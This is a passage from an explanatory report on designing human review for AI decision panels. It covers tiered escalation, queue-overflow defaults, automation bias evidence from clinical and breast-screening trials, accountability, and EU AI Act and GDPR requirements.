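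Selective feedback is a problem here too. If the system never sends tax fraud cases to a new analyst, it never learns that she is good at them. Assigning a small share of cases to reviewers at random would provide the missing evidence, though it would make a few assignments worse.

### Small panels first, people last

Better assignment makes each review more useful, while a tiered design reduces the number of reviews. A small panel judges every case, a larger panel judges those on which the small one disagrees, and people review any that are still unresolved. Liu's money-saving panel, which called two more models only if the first two disagreed, has both machine tiers but no human one. The first two models disagreed on 3% of school maths questions, 11% of MATH-500 and 70% of GPQA, so the panel averaged 2.1, 2.2 and 3.4 calls per question. Its accuracy matched the full panel's on every test.

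That match is to be expected. If the first two models agree, the other two can at most tie the vote, so the early answer nearly always wins. Stopping early reproduces the four-model vote, but that vote may be wrong, and on GPQA it was right only 37% of the time.

Stopping early also misses disagreement that a deferral design could have used. On MATH-500, the first two models agreed on 89% of questions and all four agreed on 85%, so at least one of the models that didn't run would have disagreed on about 4% of questions. On GPQA, the first two agreed on 30% and all four on 13%, so the figure is 17%. The tiered system never sends these questions to a person, as a system that required all four models to agree would.

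Two agents also agree on a wrong answer more often than four do. For keep-or-remove cases, with the 80% accuracy and 0.5 error correlation used earlier, Liu's formula gives a rate of 12% for two agents and 7% for four.

The tiers' savings depend on the price of the models. With the token counts used above, cutting calls per case from four to an average of 2.2 saves about $50,000 per million cases for Claude Fable 5.2 but only about $620 for GPT-6 Luna. With a model as cheap as Luna, the operator may as well run the full panel every time. The operator could also mix the two models. If two Luna agents judged every case and four Fable agents judged the 11% on which the Luna agents disagreed, a million cases would cost about $13,000.

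### What the middle tier may wrongly settle

The saving in reviewers can be much larger. Suppose the first panel splits on 11% of a million daily cases, and the larger panel reduces the unsettled share to 5%. People then review 50,000 cases a day instead of 110,000, which saves the work of 143 reviewers. The larger panel decides the other 60,000. If it is right on 90% of them, it makes 6,000 mistakes a day that a perfect reviewer would have prevented.

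Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs as much as 25 reviews, the 6,000 mistakes cost as much as 150,000 reviews, while the tier saves only 60,000. The earlier thresholds of 96% with perfect reviewers and 91% with reviewers who are right 95% of the time also apply to this tier.

The operator has to measure this accuracy on the cases that reach the middle tier. These cases have already split one panel, so they are harder than average, and a panel that is right on 97% of all cases may be right on a much smaller share of them. Jung and colleagues dealt with this in their sequence of models by using the cases that earlier models had passed on to set each model's threshold.

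A larger panel is also a poor way to settle conflicts of values. Seven more agents might turn the 3–2 vote on the post about "these people" into 8–4 for removal, but the new majority would mostly reflect which models and briefs the operator added. The middle tier works best when agents split because some missed a fact or read carelessly. Cases with high stakes or a legal requirement should go straight to a person.

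Finally, reviewers don't see the cases the middle tier settles, so a regular mistake there can go unnoticed for months. Reviewing a separate random sample of those cases would catch it. A 1% sample of the 60,000 takes ten hours of review a day.

### When the queue is full

Even a well-set threshold can't prevent every overload, so the operator needs a default for cases that need human review when no reviewer is free. In the KTH model, the system accepts the AI's answer when the queue is full. A system could instead hold the case until a reviewer is free or refuse to decide it, and each of these defaults burdens different people.

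| Default | What happens to a post | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, with the post visible | It stays up until a reviewer is free | Readers and anyone the post attacks |
| Hold, with the post hidden | It stays down until a reviewer is free | The author, even if the post is harmless |
| Refuse | The platform doesn't publish it and asks the author to try again later | The author, who may give up |
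| Accept the majority answer | The panel's vote decides | The author after a wrongful removal, readers after a harmful post stays up |

Holding cases until a reviewer is free works for a short surge but not for a permanent shortage of reviewers. If 10,000 more cases arrive each day than the team can review, the backlog after a week is 70,000 cases. For a team that handles 50,000 a day, that means a wait of nearly a day and a half, and the wait keeps growing. Eventually a decision comes too late to matter, as it would for a post about tomorrow's election.

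Refusing is reasonable when the person can easily go elsewhere or come back later. It is safest for the operator because it avoids a wrong decision, but the person still doesn't get what they need. A bank that refuses every doubtful loan application at busy times has in effect rejected those applicants without examining their cases. If the doubtful cases come mostly from people with unusual work histories, most of the harm falls on them.

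Accepting the majority answer keeps the system running but leads to mistakes on the cases that are hardest for it. If the panel is right on 60% of its 3–2 splits, accepting the majority answer on 10,000 of them produces 4,000 mistakes. The operator can reduce the damage by choosing the action with the lower expected cost instead of the more popular answer. With the earlier costs, that means removing any post with more than a 29% chance of breaking the rules, even if most of the panel voted to keep it.

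The best default depends on the case. Payments and permanent deletions should wait for a person. A possible threat of violence is better hidden while it waits for review. For a mild insult, the panel's vote is probably good enough. When the queue is nearly full, the operator can also free up space by letting the panel decide some of the low-stakes cases already in it.

People can also exploit the default. If a platform leaves posts up whenever its reviewers are overloaded, a coordinated group can flood the queue with borderline posts and then publish the ones it cares about. If the platform hides posts instead, the same group can report an opponent's posts in bulk to keep them hidden. Limiting how much of the queue any one account or group of accounts can fill makes both tactics harder.

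## Presenting escalated cases and checking the reviewers' decisions

A short queue helps only if reviewers decide the escalated cases better than the panel would have. They may not, because cases that are hard for the panel are often hard for people too.

Suppose a moderator judges a random sample of 1,000 posts and gets 950 (95%) right. The panel would have settled 900 of those posts itself and escalated the other 100. She is right on 875 of the posts it would have settled and 75 of those it would have escalated. As a reviewer she sees only escalated posts, so her accuracy is 75%.

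At the earlier prices, an operator who assumes the reviewer is 95% accurate expects sending her a case to cost 4.5 on average, but it costs 14.5. If the panel's majority is right on 72% of these posts, acting on it costs 14 on average, so the panel should decide them itself.

The operator can compare the reviewer's accuracy with that of the panel's majority on a labelled sample of escalated cases. With 400 cases, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Splitting the results by type of case is useful because the same reviewer may be more accurate than the panel on slang but less accurate on spam.

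### When a person adds something

People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This is a demanding comparison, because a team can do better than people working alone and still do worse than the AI. MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, says one condition that favours combinations is that people already outperform the AI on the task.

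Those experiments are from 2023 or earlier, but newer trials with doctors look similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors used the AI for a first opinion and others for a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

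In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see an AI assistant's answer with its sources and revise their answer if they wished. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which its accuracy can be calculated. The physicians might therefore have scored higher by copying the assistant every time, though the comparison is rough because they also answered other questions.

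A deferral design is different because people see only the cases where the AI is weak. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested people on images that a model had deferred. The model was right on half of them, and people were right on about 60%. So the poor average for combinations isn't an argument against deferral itself, but it is a good reason to measure the accuracy of both the AI and the person before assuming that the person is better.

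### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers scripted the suggestions, and real tools don't give a run of perfect answers followed by frequent errors, so the drop in ordinary work could be much smaller.

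Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the effects of both wrong AI advice and deferral in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. When the AI was wrong about a condition, this group made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI.

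For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians also left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI at work. Some seem to have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box beforehand confirming that it doesn't mean this. A moderator could likewise take an escalation as a hint that the post is probably fine. The operator should therefore count wrongful removals and wrongly kept posts separately, since overall accuracy can hide a shift from one to the other.

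The deferral in this trial was also better than any real system could achieve, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial that found little harm from showing pathologists the AI's answer. They became less accurate after seeing it in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120. Pathologists adopted the AI's mistake in 12 of those 120 observations (10%), a far lower rate than among the radiologists given scripted suggestions.

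The physicians in Chanda's study were in between. When they were wrong and the assistant was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. If they had trusted it blindly, the first figure would be close to 100% and the second close to zero. After seeing the assistant's answer, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

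Some people rely on AI too little. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but it contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who mostly kept to their own judgment. Specialists judging images in their own field have more reason to trust themselves. The same reluctance to rely on AI occurs in breast screening, where it can lead to deaths.

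### What happened when AI joined breast screening

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that most organised European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. When the two disagree, and often when both see something suspicious, a further review, called arbitration or consensus, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading is in effect a deferral design with human agents, so replacing one reader with an AI is a good test of how people settle disagreements between a person and a machine.

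In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. They compared the two original readers with one of those readers plus Google's AI. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrates every case that either reader flags.

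| Result | Two human readers | One reader plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to arbitration, centre 1 | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Cases sent to arbitration, centre 2 | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |

Arbitration more than doubled at centre 1, but the AI replaced so many ordinary readings that total reading time would fall by 36% there and by 44% at centre 2. That assumes an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Detection was about the same.

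The table also shows a missed opportunity to catch interval cancers, which appear between two screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. One reader plus the AI flagged twice as many of them as two readers did, but the arbiters dismissed most of those flags. Overall, the arbiters wrongly overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer and rightly overruled it on 2,307 women without. So 96% of those decisions were right, but the arbiters dismissed one cancer for every 25 false alarms they avoided.

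Some of the 93 would have been hard to confirm in any case. The AI had marked only the wrong places in 36 of the 84 whose cancer had a recorded location. The arbiters could also compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't analyse. This probably helped them reject false alarms, but seeing no change may also have reassured them too much. About three quarters of the wrongly dismissed women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with the AI.

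*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* had estimated the effect of the same swap without new arbiters. It estimated that detection would rise by 17.7% to 20.2%, depending on a site's arbitration rule, with 60.3% more arbitration readings. When Warren's arbiters made the decisions, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The two studies used different women, but the comparison shows fairly clearly that an estimate of a deferral design's accuracy is of little use to a builder until real reviewers have judged the escalated cases.

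The same reluctance appeared in live screening in a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms, and a case that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, of 54,991 women, about 10% went to discussion and 2.5% were recalled.

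| Who flagged the case | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often as women flagged by only one radiologist, but the AI-flagged women they recalled were six times as likely to have cancer. Multiplying the two columns gives about ten cancers for every 1,000 AI-only flags and five for every 1,000 flags from one radiologist. Distrust of the AI would explain this pattern, but the Swedish researchers point out that signs of cancer that software can detect and people can't easily see would explain it too. Only follow-up can show how many cancers the radiologists missed in their discussions.

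Reviewing the AI's flags separately can still find cancers that routine reading misses. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish service that screened 10,889 women as usual and hid the AI's results until the routine reading was over. Reviewers then examined the cases of 1,345 women whom the AI had flagged but the routine reading had not recalled. They recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, so in those cases the AI's flags prompted people to reconsider decisions they had already made.

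RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch strategy that comes closest to a full deferral design. The AI decides a case alone when it is certain, and two radiologists read the rest. On past mammograms, the AI decided 38% of cases, and the results were nearly the same as with standard double reading. The strategy detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The AI was also much better at telling cancer from normal tissue when it was certain (AUROC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). But the AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, and most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram. A clinic could address this by having radiologists check every recall the AI proposes.

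MASAI, the large Swedish randomised trial, tested a different use of AI. Its AI gave each examination a risk score that decided whether one or two radiologists read it, and also helped them find suspicious areas. The AI had no vote, so there were no human–machine disagreements for a panel to settle. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier analysis found 44% less reading work with AI. This is strong evidence for using AI, like a threshold, to decide how much human attention a case gets.

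### What to show the reviewer, and when

The evidence favours first showing a moderator only the post about "these people" and its thread, and asking for her provisional answer before she sees the five agents' 3–2 vote or any of their reasons.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested that order on trainee teachers. Each read 12 classroom scenarios with AI advice, half of it sound and half misleading. One randomly assigned group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing the advice, and another saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a right final answer were 1.91 times as high for those who judged first. For example, if 40% of the advice-first group's answers were right, 56% of the other group's would be.

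When the advice was sound, judging first seemed to lower the odds slightly (odds ratio 0.82, confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), though the loss could be real or due to chance. People who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. For escalated cases, this possible loss is probably worth accepting, because the panel's majority is wrong far more often on them than on ordinary cases.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* reports a similar result. People judging deferred images were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the model's answer and 60.2% when they didn't. They were also right more often when they knew that the model had deferred (60.4% compared with 57.4%), perhaps because they concentrated harder. That benefit seems to conflict with the finding that clinicians undertreated after a deferral. One difference is that the clinicians still saw the AI's predictions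 for the patient's other conditions, which may have made a missing prediction look like a "no". Telling reviewers that the panel was divided seems sensible, provided that the operator checks how this affects their decisions.

Showing reviewers the vote count is harder to justify. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Each AI was right 70% of the time and explained its answer. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the AIs strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to go along with them, but wide disagreement confused people, and escalated cases are mostly the ones with wide disagreement. However, the participants were crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks, and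 a trained moderator may cope better with a 3–2 split.

Visible disagreement can also make a reliable panel look unreliable. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that as a panel of independent advisers grows, its majority can become more reliable while dissent becomes more likely. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority of a seven-member panel is right 87% of the time, and at least one member dissents 92% of the time. A reviewer who treats any dissent as a warning would then see a warning in almost every case. An operator who shows votes should also show how often the majority was right in past cases with the same split, for example 60% of the time for 3–2 splits.

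Reasons are more useful than votes because the reviewer can check them, but they can also mislead. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the assistant's sources supported its answer. Physicians who were wrong switched to the assistant's correct answer in 76.9% of cases when at least one source seemed to support it, compared with 34.0% when none did. But when the assistant was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without it. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answer, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Other kinds of explanation haven't protected people either. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations marked on the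 images didn't significantly help.

Those experiments mostly presented the case for one answer. A divided panel can provide the best argument for each side. This should make weak arguments easier to spot, since the opposing agent may already have found the flaw. Each argument should appear with the passage of the policy or thread it relies on, and the two sides should get similar space. Otherwise, the side with three agents will look stronger because it has more text.

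The screen can also show what is in dispute. For the example post, that might be "Does 'these people' mean the refugees discussed in the thread?" and "If so, does the rule on protected groups cover refugees?" The moderator can answer the first by reading the thread. If the policy doesn't settle the second, she knows that she needs a ruling rather than a closer reading. No published trial seems to have tested this kind of summary. A model has to write the summary, and if it misreads the post, it will write the wrong questions. This is another reason to have the reviewer judge the post before seeing the summary.

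If a provisional answer adds 15 seconds to a one-minute review, a platform with 50,000 escalations a day needs about 30 more reviewers working each day. It could reserve the two-step process for cases where a mistake would be serious, or use it on a random sample to measure how much the panel's arguments change reviewers' minds.

### When one reviewer isn't enough

Sending a hard case to several reviewers helps if the case has a right answer. If each reviewer is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five is right 90% of the time. Reviewers with the same training share errors, just as agents do, so the real gain will be smaller.

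Adding reviewers does little to make decisions on contested cases more consistent, because the outcome still depends mostly on which reviewers get the case. Suppose 60% of a platform's moderators would remove a certain post and 40% would keep it. If two identical posts each go to one random moderator, they get different outcomes 48% of the time. If a majority of three moderators decides each post, the outcomes differ 46% of the time, and with five moderators they still differ 43% of the time.

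A policy ruling, such as one on whether refugees are a protected group, fixes this with less effort. The ruling may be wrong, but the platform can publish it, defend it and change it, which is difficult with thousands of inconsistent individual judgments.

To find the cases that need a ruling, the operator can send a small random share of escalated cases to two reviewers who don't see each other's answers. If reviewers agree on 90% of suspected scams but only 55% of posts about migration, a clearer rule will help with the migration posts, while the scams just need more staff. The operator also needs the reviewers' reasons, because if they disagreed only because one of them didn't open the thread, the solution is to present the case better rather than write a new rule.

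In breast screening, pairs or small groups of arbiters discuss a case and reach one decision. De Vries and colleagues calculated that their main design would save 31% of all readings with one arbiter for each case flagged only by the AI, 25% with two and 19% with three. Discussion lets one arbiter point out what another missed, but people can go along with a confident colleague as readily as agents do in a debate, so it's better to record each arbiter's answer before the discussion.

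Separate answers also let people and machines be combined statistically. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because the two make different errors. Combining answers doesn't help when there is only one reviewer and one panel verdict on a yes-or-no question, since any disagreement should be settled in favor of whichever is more accurate. With two or three reviewers, the panel's verdict can count as another vote, weighted by the panel's record on escalated cases.

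### Fatigue and routine approval

Reviewers who are tired or rushed may start approving whatever the screen suggests. A trial's registration on MedPath lists time pressure, long shifts and mental fatigue as reasons to expect more automation bias among doctors. This is plausible, but it is the trial's rationale, not a result, and none of the experiments above measured how decisions change over a working day. Operators can measure this change by assigning cases at random and comparing reviewers' accuracy in the first and last hours of a shift.

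A quick review can still be a careful one. In the Scottish study, reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the AI's flags and found three of the 11 extra cancers among those. They recalled under 1% of the women they reviewed that quickly and 17% of those they spent one to two minutes on, as one would expect if they dismissed obvious false alarms and slowed down for the rest. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on every case, however difficult, is more worrying.

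Agreement with the panel is a better sign. If the majority is right on 60% of the 3–2 splits and a reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time, she can be right on at most 65%, even if she is right every time she disagrees. At the earlier prices, a reviewer who raises accuracy from 60% to 65% is worth a little more than she costs, while one who always agrees costs money without improving accuracy. An independent reviewer with 75% accuracy would agree with that majority only about 55% of the time.

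Reviewers could just as well reject flags routinely, particularly where most are false alarms. On what is known so far, a reviewer who dismissed all 1,345 of the AI's flags in Scotland would have been right about 99% of the time but would have missed all 11 cancers. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging such a reviewer.

Asking reviewers how they feel about the AI won't reveal the problem either. The nurses who accepted half of the wrong recommendations reported less trust in them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence didn't depend on whether the AI was right.

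The most direct check is to mix in unmarked cases with known answers. If one case in 50 is a test, a moderator who reviews 400 a day sees eight, or about 160 in a month of 20 working days. The panel's majority should have been wrong in half of the test cases and right in the other half. Otherwise reviewers may learn to reject everything. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which people's trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. If a moderator follows the majority on 60 of the 80 cases where it was wrong, something needs to change, and it may well be her daily quota or the screen she works from. Lahore University of Management Sciences has registered a trial with 50 participants, DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to test whether physicians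 are less likely to accept an AI's mistakes when they are told its usual accuracy and shown its colour-coded confidence on each case.

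## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

When a moderator follows the panel's majority into a mistake, the author of the post will want to know who decided to remove it and why. People who favour deferral often argue that it answers those questions better than a vote does. Their argument has four premises:

1. A named person decides each escalated case.
2. That person has the authority to reject the panel's answer.
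3. That person has the information, and the time to use it, to notice when the panel is wrong.
4. That person can give the reasons for the decision.

If all four are true, the author can ask for reasons from someone who could have decided differently, but there is no such person to ask when the decision came from a 3–2 vote among five prompts.

### Testing the premises

A named person decides only the cases that the system escalates. If a platform judges a million posts a day with 95% coverage, 950,000 of those decisions have no named person behind them, just as in a consensus design. The post's author also seldom learns the moderator's name. Platforms have good reasons to hide moderators' identities, since angry users might harass them, so in practice the moderator answers to an employer and the author deals with the company.

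**The person has authority.** A moderator may be formally free to overrule the panel but still be penalized for doing so. Suppose her employer scores her on how often an auditor agrees with her, and the auditor sees the panel's majority decision first. She then risks a lower score each time she overrules the majority. Her authority is also limited to keeping or removing individual posts, so she can't change the rule that made the case hard.

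A human reviewer needs enough time and information to judge a case. She can't read a thread of 40 replies in ten seconds. If she sees only what the AI system collected, she can catch bad reasoning but not a missing fact.

A person can give reasons for a decision, but people, like language models, can invent a justification after the fact. If the moderator picks "hostile rhetoric" from a menu, or approves a paragraph that a model drafted, the file contains a reason that may have played no part in her decision. A reason she writes before seeing the panel's arguments is better evidence of why she decided as she did. She can also answer follow-up questions about it, and her employer can hold her to it in the next similar case.

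The argument therefore holds for some deferral designs but not others. Putting a person at the end of the process satisfies only its first premise.

### Blaming the nearest person

If the other premises fail, deferring to a human can make accountability worse, because it provides someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

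One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the accident. Early headlines blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

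In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software misidentified her, and the automatic braking that might have stopped the car was off while the software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish's point about aircraft autopilots applies most directly to escalation. She describes certification rules under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If an operator counts an escalation as a success once the case reaches the review queue, every later mistake by definition counts as the reviewer's.

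A panel also makes it hard to find anyone else responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, which Elish lists among the barriers to accountability in computing. Suppose the five moderation agents and a reviewer wrongly remove a post. A developer had updated one of the models the week before. One employee had written a vague prompt, another had set the threshold, and a manager at a staffing contractor had set the quota that gave the reviewer ten seconds to decide. Each of them can reasonably blame the others.

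### When a reviewer can fairly take responsibility

Sometimes the machine is blamed instead of its operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. The screen wrongly indicated that the machine hadn't delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. Elish gives several reasons why press reports blamed the computer and not the technicians: the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, the machine hadn't performed as designed, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

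Defenders of deferral can reply that the crumple zone is an objection to bad review, and that it fails if certain conditions are met. The reviewer must be able to reject the panel's answer without penalty, see the original evidence, take longer over a hard case and pass on a case she can't judge. The organisation must remain responsible for what it controls, including the choice of models, the threshold, the staffing and any mistake the whole panel shares. Any inquiry into a failure should start with the system.

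Under those conditions it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for careless work. They are expensive, though, because slower reviews require more staff.

One organisation should answer to an injured person for the whole decision, then recover its losses from suppliers under its contracts with them. This addresses the problem of many hands, which better review can't solve because the injured person still wouldn't know whom to approach. The arrangement works equally well for consensus designs.

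### Responsibility in a consensus design

Defenders of consensus designs can argue that these designs make responsibility clearer. The organisation chose the agents, wrote the prompts and set the voting rule, so it can't blame a moderator. It can publish the rule, for example that three of five votes remove a post, and an outsider can check whether the system followed it in every case, which nobody can do for 167 moderators. The organisation can also run the system on two versions of a case that differ only in the author's nationality, which is a cleaner test for discrimination than comparing different moderators' decisions on different days.

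Uniform treatment matters to the people affected. An author whose post is removed under a strict rule has less reason to complain if everyone else's similar posts are removed too.

Although the voting rule is simple, publishing it reveals little about why a post came down, because the votes come from models whose workings nobody can fully explain. A supplier's update to those models can change the outcomes while the published rule stays the same. A uniform rule also repeats the same mistake in every similar case. Some people have circumstances that no rule anticipated, and they need someone who can listen and make an exception. A good appeals process partly meets that need, but only for people who know about it and have the energy to use it.

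Responsibility is clear in a consensus design only if the organisation accepts it. A company that answers every complaint with "our system found a violation" avoids scapegoating anyone but still fails to justify its decisions.

### Who should settle conflicts of values

Some of the hardest cases depend on a question the rules leave open, such as whether refugees are a protected group. A policy ruling settles it for every post at once, whereas moderators deciding separately will treat similar posts differently.

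The case for deciding one post at a time is that general rules are often too broad. A rule that protects refugees might also lead moderators to remove a refugee's bitter joke about how newspapers describe refugees. For this reason, courts in common-law countries develop rules from individual cases. Judges publish their reasons and follow earlier judgments, but moderators usually do neither, so their decisions don't develop into rules.

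Neither a moderator nor a majority of prompts has a mandate from the people affected to decide for them. A platform's policy team has only a weak mandate, but it can at least consult people, publish its choice and defend it. For a public agency, the decision belongs to the legislature or to a formal rule-making process.

A consensus design still raises the question, because whoever chooses the agents' briefs gives some values more weight than others. If the operator replaced the legal agent with a second harm-prevention agent, the 3–2 vote to keep the post would probably become a 3–2 vote to remove it. That replacement would be a policy decision, even if the operator thought of it as a software adjustment.

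It is better to use individual cases to find the conflicts and policy to settle them. The moderator decides on the post right away, because its author can't wait months, and records the question it raised. If the question keeps coming up, the policy's owner answers it, and the platform reopens the earlier decisions that the answer would change. Reviewers can keep handling cases that are unlikely to recur.

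### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that affect hiring, credit and access to public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
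- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover most of the premises about authority and information. They don't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a consensus design can comply if competent people monitor it and can overrule it.

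Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera feed against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Two officers discussing the same screen would arguably not meet this requirement, because the second could follow the first. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match does the most harm.

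None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

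A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on every automated result. The Court of Justice of the EU made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, only the bank would have had a duty to explain the decision to the applicant, and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

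The same reasoning could apply to a panel. If a bank's staff follow 98 of every 100 recommendations the panel makes to refuse an applicant, a court could treat the panel's vote as the decision, and a supplier that runs the panel could owe the applicant an explanation. The Court set no percentage, so a bank can't know how often its staff must disagree. A high rate of agreement may also mean that the panel is good. The bank is safer if it can show that staff examined the evidence and sometimes changed the result.

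Sending uncertain cases to a person doesn't take the other cases outside Article 22 either. If the system refuses a loan by itself because all five agents agreed, no person took part in that decision. The bank needs one of Article 22's exceptions, or it can let the agents approve loans and send every proposed refusal to a person.

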